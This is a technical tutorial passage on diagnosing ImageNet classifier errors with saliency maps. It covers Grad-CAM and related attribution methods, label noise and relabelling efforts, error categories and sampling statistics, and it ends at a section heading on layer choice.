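# Diagnosing image classifier errors with saliency maps

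## What a saliency map of a wrong prediction shows

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each region of an image by how much that region contributed to a classifier's score for a chosen class. When the classifier mislabels a photograph, the map can show whether it responded to the labelled object, part of that object, another object in the frame, or the background. Two classifiers may get the same photograph wrong for different reasons that need different fixes. For example, one may answer "boat" because of the water, while another may confuse a ferry with a barge.

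### Classifiers, scores and errors

Most work on saliency maps concerns convolutional neural networks, which take an image as a grid of pixel values and pass it through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides many small detectors, whose settings are learned in training, across the whole grid. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly it responds at each place. Detectors in the first layers respond to simple patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of one colour. Later layers take the earlier feature maps as input, so their detectors can respond to larger and more complicated things, such as fur or a wheel. The feature maps also become coarser in later layers. In VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network that Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman introduced in 2014, the input image is 224 by 224 pixels and the last convolutional layer produces feature maps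 of 14 by 14 cells.

The remaining layers combine these feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z is the logit and p the probability, then for class c

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Take an invented case with three classes, in which a photograph of a volcano by the sea gets a logit of 9 for "sandbar", 8 for "volcano" and 5 for "seashore". Softmax gives these about 72%, 27% and 1%, and the classifier answers "sandbar". The answer is wrong, yet the logit for the true class is high. An error is a matter of rank, and there may be plenty of evidence for the right class in a picture that the network gets wrong.

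ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which researchers trained and tested most of these networks, has 1,000 classes in its usual competition version. Some are broad, like "volcano", and others are narrow, like "tiger cat" and "boxer" (the dog breed). Each photograph has one label, even if other things are in the frame. Top-1 error is the share of test photographs for which the highest-scoring class differs from the label. Top-5 error is the share for which the label is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

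A saliency map is always made for one class, called the target class. In a Harvard lecture, Protopapas describes the map as showing which pixels are responsible for a class's score on a given image. The simplest way to make one is to cover a patch of the image, run the network again, note how far the target class's score falls, and repeat this for every patch. Other methods work backwards through the network from the score and need far fewer runs. With either approach, changing the target class changes the map. The teaching page *CNN Explainers* gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs, where the same photograph can be used to make one heatmap of how cat-like each part is and another of how dog-like.

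A saliency map of a wrong prediction has two natural targets, the predicted class and the true class, which are the same when the prediction is correct. The map for the predicted class shows which parts of the image supported the mistake, and the map for the true class shows which parts supported the correct answer. Both maps usually explain the logit, not the probability. Softmax makes each class's probability depend on every class's logit, so in the invented case above, the probability of "sandbar" would rise if the evidence for "volcano" weakened, even if the sand didn't change.

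### The VGG-16 study

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a new way of drawing saliency maps and tried it on the mistakes of VGG-16. A conference version followed in October 2017 and a longer journal version in 2020. The journal version reports that VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 30.38% and a top-5 error of 10.89% on ImageNet. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so the network's first answer was wrong for about 15,000 of them. For nearly two-thirds of those, the correct class was among its next four answers.

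Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly it affects the target class's score, and adds them up. The result separates classes well but is as coarse as the feature maps. An older method, guided backpropagation, passes only positive signals back to the pixels. It gives sharp, edge-like pictures, but they hardly depend on the target class. For a photograph of a boxer dog beside a tiger cat, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation highlighted both animals whichever one was the target, and the two pictures were indistinguishable. The method would therefore be useless for comparing a predicted class with the true one, so they multiplied its result by Grad-CAM's, pixel by pixel. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, keeps the fine detail only where Grad-CAM finds support for the target class.

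Selvaraju and colleagues listed the photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and drew two Guided Grad-CAM maps for each, one for the correct class and one for the predicted class.

One of the photographs was labeled "volcano", but VGG-16 classified it as "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, and the map for "volcano" highlighted the mountain. The network had detected both parts of the scene but scored "sandbar" higher. This was only a top-1 error, because "volcano" was still among the network's five best guesses. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the error partly to class ambiguity, meaning that more than one ImageNet class can be a defensible answer for the same picture.

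The classifier labeled a second photograph "syringe", and the ambiguity in this one is much harder to see. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that a person looking at the photograph alone would find the answer hard to explain. The map for "syringe" highlights the part of the image responsible for the score, so the viewer can judge whether that part resembles a syringe. With the volcano, the map confirmed an explanation that a careful viewer might have guessed. Maps save the most work in cases like the syringe, where the viewer would have little idea what caused the error.

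Selvaraju and colleagues concluded from these examples that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". They noted that Carl Vondrick and colleagues had observed something similar in *HOGgles*, a 2013 study that visualized the features object detectors relied on. Those detectors belonged to an earlier generation of computer vision, so the observation is not specific to convolutional networks.

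Out of some 15,000 errors, the workshop version shows four photographs, the first full version six and the journal version four. Selvaraju and colleagues don't say how they chose these examples or how often a map made an error look reasonable. The examples are enough to prove that such errors exist, but not to show whether they make up most of VGG-16's mistakes or a small minority.

Hindsight can also make a map seem reasonable. A viewer who knows that the network answered "syringe" will look for something syringe-like in the bright patch, and in a cluttered photograph will often find it. Ruling this out would require mixing in maps for classes that the network had ranked low, and asking people who did not know which maps were which whether those looked reasonable too. The study of VGG-16's errors had no such comparison. Its claim also softened between versions. In the caption of the first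 full version, Selvaraju and colleagues attributed all six errors partly to class ambiguity, while in the journal version they wrote that with Grad-CAM the mistakes "seem justifiable" and attributed only some failures to ambiguity.

In the volcano example, the saliency map doesn't show how close VGG-16 came to the right answer, even though Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that the network "knows" where the volcano is. Its five best guesses show that it came fairly close, but the map could have looked much the same if "volcano" had been nowhere near the top. Grad-CAM rescales each map to values between 0 and 1, so a faint response to the true class can look as bright as a strong one.

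In another experiment in the journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 called it an "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" from 0.2 to less than 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted the animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues reasonably took as a sign that the method is robust to such tampering. But this also means that a map can locate the true object when the network has almost ruled out the true class, which is a problem for anyone diagnosing an error. The map for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background, where nothing looked like an airliner, so it did not make the prediction any more reasonable. This error was manufactured, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to explain.

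### Where, what and why

A saliency map marks where in the image the evidence for a class lay. A full explanation of an error also requires knowing which feature at that location the network responded to, and why training led the network to connect that feature with that class. Even a sharp map of a single image shows neither.

The foreground produced the score for "sandbar", perhaps through its pale colour, a long horizontal band, the line where land meets water, or some mixture of these. These features all occupy the same pixels, so any of them would produce roughly the same map. The heading "foreground" is correct in every case, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A grey version of the photograph could help, because the mistake should disappear if the classifier relied on colour but persist if it relied on the horizontal band.

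In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network correctly predicted "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM map highlighted the cat but was too coarse to show why the network had chosen that particular kind of cat. Guided Grad-CAM also brought out the stripes, pointed ears and eyes. A map that highlights the stripes makes the tail an unlikely reason for the prediction, but it still shows only location and does not separate the stripes' colour, direction and spacing. The fine detail also comes from guided backpropagation, and later tests have raised doubts about how much its outlines depend on the model and how much on the edges in the photograph.

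In the journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues try to identify the feature more directly. Some detectors in a trained network respond fairly consistently to one recognisable thing, and David Bau and colleagues had developed an automatic way to name them by comparing the area where a detector responds with the areas that people have marked as showing, say, water or a door. Selvaraju and colleagues applied this method to a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. They ranked the detectors in the last convolutional layer by their importance for the predicted class and looked up the names of the five highest and five lowest. Positive importance means that the presence of the concept raises the class score, and strongly negative importance means that its absence does. For a correctly recognised bookshop, the top names included "book" and "shelf", and the bottom names included "sky", "road", "water" and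 "car".

In one example, the network wrongly answered "rope bridge" for a scene with no rope in it, and the important detectors were labeled "water" and "bridge". These labels explain the error better than any heatmap of the same picture could, because they identify what the network responded to and, since no rope detector is among them, suggest that it didn't need rope to give that answer. One could test this explanation on pictures of other bridges over water.

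The list of names can be incomplete, though. In another scene, the Grad-CAM map highlighted a door and a staircase, and the network predicted "elevator door", but the list did not include a door. To keep out noisy names, Selvaraju and colleagues required each detector to have an overlap of at least 0.05 with the marked areas, and the door detectors fell below that threshold. Such a list can also include only concepts that somebody has marked in advance.

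The misclassified image cannot show why a network learned a feature. If nearly all the bridges over water in the training photographs had ropes, training would have done little to make the network use the ropes. One could find out whether that happened here only by looking through those photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues examined the training images for another classifier, which distinguished doctors from nurses partly by face and hair, and found that an imbalance in those images was the cause.

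Saliency maps are only one part of diagnosing an error. The investigator first checks that the classifier, and not the label, was wrong, then compares the maps for the predicted class and the true class. The investigator also tests whether the maps reflect the model at all. If they do, changing the image can show which feature in the highlighted region produced the score, and searching other images shows whether that feature causes the same mistake in them.

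## Deciding whether the classifier was really wrong

Top-1 error counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the label, even when the label is wrong. One photograph in ImageNet's validation set shows a suspension bridge beside a cliff but is labeled "pier", so a network that predicts "suspension bridge" is marked wrong. The map for that prediction would correctly highlight the bridge, and an investigator who trusted the label would try to work out why the network mistook a pier for a bridge. The map for "pier" would highlight something too, because Grad-CAM rescales every map. An investigator therefore has to check the label before reading any map.

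Wrong labels are much more common among errors than among photographs in general. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 103 public classifiers on the validation photographs and compared their failures with newer labels. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs, and for 28% of the quarter that one ResNet-50 (a fifty-layer convolutional network) got wrong. A group of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels all failed on the same 1,892 photographs, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were hard photographs, with one correctly labelled object that none of the 66 could name. Choosing the errors that most classifiers share will therefore mostly select photographs with faulty labels.

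### Where the wrong labels come from

ImageNet's labels are the search terms used to find its photographs. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset's creators searched the web for each class name and showed the results to paid online workers. The workers only had to confirm that an object of that class was present, not classify the photograph, and they did not know what the other classes were.

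Tsipras and colleagues repeated this check on 10,000 validation photographs and also asked workers about other plausible class names. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted another name at least as often as the official one. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from two or more classes, and in nearly a third of those, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (the spiked German helmet) often show a more prominent military uniform. Networks still tend to predict "pickelhaube" for them, probably because they have learned which of the two labels ImageNet usually gives such photographs.

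Some ImageNet classes were flawed from the start. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) examines "tiger cat", the class of the cat in the Grad-CAM photograph with the boxer. The official definition is a cat with a striped coat, but the class also contains South American wild cats and many tigers. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes for the same thing. The "canoe" class has mostly canoes in the training set and only kayaks in the validation set, so a network that fails on it may still have learned correctly from the training images.

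Animal labels are a particular problem because few people can tell the species apart. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which ecologists helped check 13,450 validation photographs, mostly of wild animals. The study found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes.

Several groups have relabelled parts of the validation set, but they often disagree. Kisel and colleagues found that more than one group had reviewed 57.2% of the photographs, and that the reviewers' labels all matched for only 33% of the set.

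### The 2026 relabelling

The most thorough attempt so far to relabel ImageNet is ReImageNet, released in August 2026 and described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The team trained seven annotators, none of them subject experts, and gave them the classes in 97 groups of related ones. For each class, the annotators first studied the photographs and wrote a working definition. They then drew a box around every object of an ImageNet class that a viewer would notice at once, with optional suggestions from an object detector and an image-text model. They had earlier tried to box everything visible, but when objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. Some labels needed further research. For example, a reverse image search for a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" led to a wildlife biologist in Utah,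 and the new label is "sidewinder".

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including the labels of the 3.8% of photographs that contained no object from any ImageNet class. They also found that 33.3% of the photographs had more than one valid label. By their counts, the original label is the only valid one for 28,685 photographs, or 57%. For the other 43%, simply comparing the classifier's prediction with the original label can mislead.

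ReImageNet also has errors. A second round of checking was still under way when it was released, the annotators relied on online references for wildlife, and the suggestions may have influenced them. Guo compared it with ReaL, a relabelling from 2020, and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the photographs. An investigator can use both as a first filter, but should look closely at any photograph on which they differ.

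### How accurate classifiers are now

Volkov and colleagues also measured how the new labels change accuracy, leaving out photographs with no ImageNet object and counting any valid label as correct. Supervised models learn from photographs with class labels, and image-text models learn from pictures with captions. Multimodal language models accept both pictures and text as input and produce text.

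| Model | Type | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Image-text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language | 69.5% | 74.9% |

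The multimodal models gained five to six points, while the supervised models gained at most 1.2. This is probably because the supervised models learned the patterns in the original labels, including the mistakes, so some of their answers that used to count as right no longer do after the labels are corrected.

An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026), shows this more directly. It covers the first 625 relabelled classes, which leave out most wildlife. EVA-02 scored 90.1% with the original labels and 90.0% with the new ones, but only 84.4% of the photographs counted as correct under both. On nearly 6% of the photographs, its answer matched the original label but was wrong by the new ones, so a list of errors drawn up with the original labels would leave these out.

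In the March study, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% with the new labels, which narrowed its gap with EVA-02 from about 14 points to 8. These scores depend heavily on how the question is asked. On a sample of 625 photographs with the original labels, GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when it chose between the label and three random classes, 90.7% when the three alternatives were easily confused with the label, and 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 names. When it described the object freely and software matched its words to the nearest class name, its accuracy on the new labels was 77.6% instead of 82.4%. The GPT-5.4 figure in the table also comes from free answers, so it may underestimate the model's accuracy.

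### Sorting the errors that remain

Once the bad labels are set aside, the remaining errors can be sorted by kind. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this by hand for two very accurate models in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). ViT-3B is a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with three billion parameters, and Greedy Soups averages the weights of several trained networks.

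"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" reports a review of ViT-3B's answers on 20,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Earlier researchers had listed all the valid labels they could find for each one. With a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, ViT-3B should have disagreed with the original label on about 2,100 photographs, but only 676 of its answers were missing from the longer lists. A panel of five reviewers examined all 676 and concluded that in 298 cases the answer was correct or unclear, or the label was at fault. That left 378 mistakes, fewer than one in five of the original disagreements. In one overturned case, the panel accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up what its taxis looked like. The panel rated about 41% of the 378 as obviously wrong to anyone who knew the classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough.

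In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) turned the panel's scheme into software and applied it to 962 models. The software first removes apparent errors caused by overlapping classes or by several objects in one photograph. It then tests the remaining errors against the panel's four categories, from least to most serious, and leaves any that fit none of them as unexplained. Other schemes include Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang's five error types.

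Classes overlap when two names fit the same object. "Tusker" is a correct answer for an African elephant with tusks, even if the label is "African elephant". Such cases made up at most 8.5% of any model's top-1 errors. A saliency map adds little here, because the same object is the evidence for both names.

Photographs with several objects accounted for up to 60% of top-1 errors, and the share was larger for more accurate models. One photograph labeled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence, so all three answers are valid. A saliency map can show which object led to the classifier's answer. It can also reveal an answer that was right by luck, for example if the score for "fence" came mostly from the barn.

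The table gives the shares of the four remaining categories among the mistakes that survived review, 378 for ViT-3B and 249 for Greedy Soups.

| Category | ViT-3B, panel | ViT-3B, software | Greedy Soups, panel | Greedy Soups, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained confusion | 64.0% | 59.3% | 69.1% | 64.7% |
| True class outside the vocabulary | 14.3% | 13.0% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| Unusual example | 7.9% | 3.2% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
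| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 8.2% | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Unexplained | – | 16.4% | – | 11.6% |

Fine-grained confusion is a mix-up between two similar classes, such as labeling a French horn "cornet". Peychev and colleagues found that it explained up to 88% of a model's remaining errors on living things and up to 50% on man-made objects. In the French horn example, the saliency maps for the two classes will tend to cover the same instrument. This makes the background an unlikely cause, but a coarse map can't show which detail of the instrument decided the prediction.

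In other cases, the photograph shows an object that has no ImageNet class, and the network predicts a similar class. One photograph labeled "syringe" also shows a chinchilla, and ViT-3B predicted "hamster". If the saliency map for "hamster" covers the animal, the network was classifying the chinchilla, and more training photographs of syringes would be unlikely to help much.

An unusual example belongs to its class but doesn't look typical of it, like a stove that ViT-3B labeled a "hamper". For such an image, a saliency map can show whether the score came from the whole object or from one odd part. Peychev and colleagues took the list of unusual photographs from the panel, so the software's figures for this category are not an independent check.

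Saliency maps are most useful for diagnosing spurious correlations, in which the network predicts an object that is absent but often appears alongside what is in the image. For example, ViT-3B predicted "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The panel also used this category for predictions that did not resemble the labelled object.

The panel judged from the photograph and the answer, while the software checked whether the predicted class and a correct one often appear together in other photographs. Neither examined what the network had responded to. Of the 52 ViT-3B errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlation, the software put only 7 in the same category and left 23 unexplained. The two methods agreed on 73% of the errors that the software could explain, but mainly because most of those were fine-grained. "Spurious correlation" is therefore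 a guess about the cause. A saliency map can supply evidence for or against it by showing whether the score for "desktop computer" came from the monitor, the desk or something else.

### Drawing a sample

A sample of errors should come at random from all the disagreements between answers and labels, because choosing striking or persistent errors distorts the result. For example, Guo selected the photographs whose labels received the lowest average probability from the 66 classifiers, taking as many as all 66 had failed on. Of the selected photographs, 58% had a wrong label.

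The investigator then sorts the sample before opening any map. A map that highlights a desk makes "spurious correlation" look like the obvious category, and the map can't then be used to test a judgement it helped to form. The sorter needs the photograph, the label, the classifier's answer and other photographs from both classes. At least two people should sort separately and then discuss the cases they disagree on. On Vasudevan and colleagues' panel, a single reviewer quite often noticed something that changed the outcome. At this stage the sorters remove cases where the label was wrong or the classifier's answer was equally valid, though the number of these cases is worth recording.

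The investigator also needs correctly classified photographs from both the true and predicted classes, with labels that have passed the same check. Suppose the map for a photograph misclassified as "desktop computer" highlights the desk. If the maps for correctly recognised desktop computers highlight the computer instead, the reliance on the desk is specific to the error. If they also highlight the desk, the network uses the desk even when it is right, and the fault extends beyond the listed errors.

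How far to trust the resulting shares depends on the size of the sample. If a share p of n randomly drawn errors falls into a category, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 28 of 200 genuine errors appear to come from spurious correlations, then p is 0.14, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, and the true share is probably between 9% and 19%. For a category with 128 of the 200 errors, or 64%, the range is 57% to 71%. Two hundred errors are enough to show which category is the largest, but not to distinguish a network where spurious correlations cause 14% of errors from one where they cause 10%. Halving the margin requires four times as many errors.

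To end up with 200 genuine errors, the investigator has to draw more than 200. At the rate Guo found for the ResNet-50, about 56 of the first 200 would have a wrong label, and photographs with several valid answers would reduce the rest further. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built the same way as ImageNet's, and judged only 53 to be genuine. They attributed 15.1% of those to spurious correlations, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. They found no significant difference from the original test set, but a sample this small could have revealed only a large one.

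The formula accounts only for sampling error. Disagreement between sorters adds further uncertainty and can matter just as much. For the same 378 errors of ViT-3B, the panel classified 13.8% as spurious correlations, while the software classified 8.2% that way.

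## Computing the map

For each error that remains after sorting, the investigator computes one map for the predicted class and one for the true class. Some methods use gradients. A forward pass runs the image through the network to produce the class scores. A backward pass then computes the gradient of one score, which is the rate at which the score would change if a given pixel or internal value changed slightly. Other methods, such as covering one patch of the image at a time, use only the scores.

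### Gradients at the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew maps from the gradient alone. If a class score were simply a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel mattered. A deep network is far more complicated, but very close to one particular image I₀ a weighted sum is a fair approximation:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

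Here S is the score of class c, w is its gradient and b is a constant. One backward pass gives w, which has three values for each pixel, one per colour channel. The map keeps the largest and ignores its sign:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

The resulting map has one value per pixel and is brightest where a slight change would move the score most, up or down. A bright patch in the "sandbar" map may therefore have counted for or against "sandbar". The maps also look speckled. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare the speckle to white noise and write that it keeps such maps from being class-specific in practice, so they are poorly suited to comparing a predicted class with the true one. SmoothGrad removes much of the speckle by averaging the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image, but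 it needs a forward and a backward pass for every copy.

Guided backpropagation produces clean outlines by altering the backward pass. Convolutional networks contain many ReLUs, steps that replace negative numbers with zero. An ordinary backward pass stops at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients, so its map is no longer the gradient of the class score. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, class it with methods that modify the backward pass.

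True gradients also have a weakness, called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates it with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where x can stand for the strength of one feature. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 0.993, so the feature accounts for the whole score. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. A gradient map can therefore leave out the feature that made the network confident in a wrong answer.

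Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by looking at the whole climb. The investigator chooses a baseline, an image meant to contain nothing, and blends it step by step into the photograph. The method averages the gradients over all the steps and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

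$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline, F is the score and α is the position along the blend. In the saturated example, the gradients between 0 and 1 average 0.993, so the feature gets full credit. In general, the pixels' contributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking the sum every time.

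When the classifier makes an error, an investigator can add up the signed contributions over a region and find, say, that the water accounts for half of the "sandbar" score. That share depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image, which gives any black pixel a contribution of exactly zero, however much the network relied on it. In a photograph of dark lava above pale sand, a black baseline would bias both maps towards the sand. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy of the photograph or an average image.

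### Grad-CAM and a two-detector example

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. If A is the k-th feature map, with Z cells, and y is the logit of class c, then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The first formula averages the gradient over a feature map to get one weight for that map. The second adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero. The backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM needs even less computation than the input gradient.

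A very small network shows what the numbers mean. Suppose that its last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. A "peak" detector responds with 4 in both upper cells and 0 below, and a "pale strip" detector responds with 6 in both lower cells and 0 above. The network averages each map, which gives 2 for the peak and 3 for the strip, and each class score is a weighted sum of the two averages. "Volcano" has weights of 2 and 0.5, and "sandbar" has weights of 0.5 and 2:

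$$y^{\text{volcano}} = 2 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 5.5, \qquad y^{\text{sandbar}} = 0.5 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 7$$

The photograph shows a volcano, and the network predicts "sandbar".

Each cell has a weight of one quarter in its map's average, so the gradient of the "volcano" score is 2/4 = 0.5 for every cell of the peak map and 0.5/4 = 0.125 for every cell of the strip map. Each upper cell of the "volcano" map is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and each lower cell is 0.125 × 6 = 0.75. The same steps give the "sandbar" map.

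| | "Volcano" map | "Sandbar" map |
|---|---|---|
| Each upper cell | 2 | 0.5 |
| Each lower cell | 0.75 | 3 |
| Sum of the four cells | 5.5 | 7 |

Each map adds up to its class score. This holds for any network that averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages into a single layer of weights w, because the order of the sums makes no difference:

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

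The bracket on the right is one cell of the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. If the output layer adds a constant to each score, the map's cells add up to the score minus that constant. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes such a map as "a rearrangement of the total utility", where the utility is the score.

With such an output layer, the map is not independent evidence that the decision was right. The "sandbar" map puts 6 of its 7 points on the strip because the strip detector contributed 6 of the 7 points in the "sandbar" score. A network with badly chosen weights would produce maps that add up to the score just as exactly. The map still helps diagnose an error because it shows where the evidence behind the wrong score is, but it doesn't show whether a pale strip is a good reason to predict "sandbar".

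The usual rescaling for display loses these totals. Dividing each map by its own highest value changes the "volcano" cells to 1 and 0.375 and the "sandbar" cells to 0.17 and 1. The rescaled maps add up to 2.75 and 2.33, so the losing class now looks stronger than the winning one. An investigator should save the raw values before drawing the maps.

The ReLU also removes information, by setting negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because negative cells tend to belong to other classes. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. But negative cells are useful for diagnosing a misclassified photograph, because in the map for the true class they mark places that counted against the right answer.

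The identity between map and score does not hold for VGG-16, the network in the original study of errors. Its last feature maps go into three more layers that can weight each location differently, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards those differences. Draelos and Carin designed a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging.

Guided Grad-CAM needs one more backward pass, which uses guided backpropagation and runs all the way to the pixels. The software enlarges the coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, then multiplies it by the result of that pass. The values in the product don't sum to a meaningful total, so an investigator can use it to look for fine detail but not to compare how much different regions contributed.

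### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion is the method of covering patches and rerunning the network. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The value for a patch is the score of the whole image minus the score with the patch covered:

$$\phi_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In the two-detector example, suppose that covering the lower half turns off the strip detector. The "sandbar" score drops from 7 to 1 and the "volcano" score from 5.5 to 4, so the network now predicts "volcano". Occlusion can thus show directly that a mistake disappears when a region is covered, whereas a gradient map gives only indirect evidence of this. A negative value means that the score rose when the patch was covered, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that such areas may contain a competing class.

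The grey square used as a cover may itself change the scores, since it is unlike anything in the training photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A 35-pixel square moved 7 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 28 positions in each direction, which requires 784 runs.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides several parts at once. It first divides the photograph into segments, usually patches of similar colour, then makes many copies with random segments hidden and runs the network on each. Finally it fits a simple model g, called a surrogate, to the resulting scores:

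$$\min_g \sum_z \pi(z)\big(S_c(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here z marks each segment as visible (1) or hidden (0), and x with subscript z is the matching copy of the image. The weight π is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalises surrogates that use many segments. Each φ is a segment's estimated contribution, positive or negative.

SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players here are the d segments. If v(S) is the class score with only the set S visible, segment i receives

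$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of segment i is the average rise in the score when that segment appears, over every order in which the segments could appear. Fifty segments have more than 10¹⁵ combinations, so software samples them. The usual method, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of surrogate as LIME, with weights chosen so that a fit to all the combinations would give the exact Shapley values.

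Occlusion and SHAP differ most when the effect of one part of an image depends on another. Suppose the "sandbar" score is 1 if both sand and water are visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either one removes the whole score, so occlusion credits each with 1, for a total of twice the score. SHAP credits each with 0.5. Now suppose either one is enough for a score of 1. Covering just one changes nothing, so the occlusion map is blank, while SHAP again credits each with 0.5. A blank occlusion map for a confident mistake may therefore mean only that the image has two parts that are each enough to cause the mistake.

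LIME and SHAP cannot distinguish between parts of the same segment. If one segment contains both the shoreline and the sand, neither method can show which of them mattered.

The last column of the table gives the extra work needed to map the true class once the predicted class is done.

| Method | Passes for one map | Finest detail | Access to internals | Extra for a second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
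| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Gradients | 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 of each | Pixel | Gradients | 20–300 backward |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Cell of a feature map | Gradients and feature maps | Part of 1 backward |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 forward, about 2 backward | Pixel | As Grad-CAM, plus an altered backward pass | About 2 backward |
| Occlusion | Hundreds forward | Patch | None | None |
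| LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 forward per masked copy, often hundreds or more | Segment | None | A new fit, no new passes |

Grad-CAM is the natural first choice for a few hundred errors, with occlusion as a follow-up on the puzzling ones. Only the methods in the last two rows work if the classifier runs on somebody else's server and returns just scores.

### Which layer

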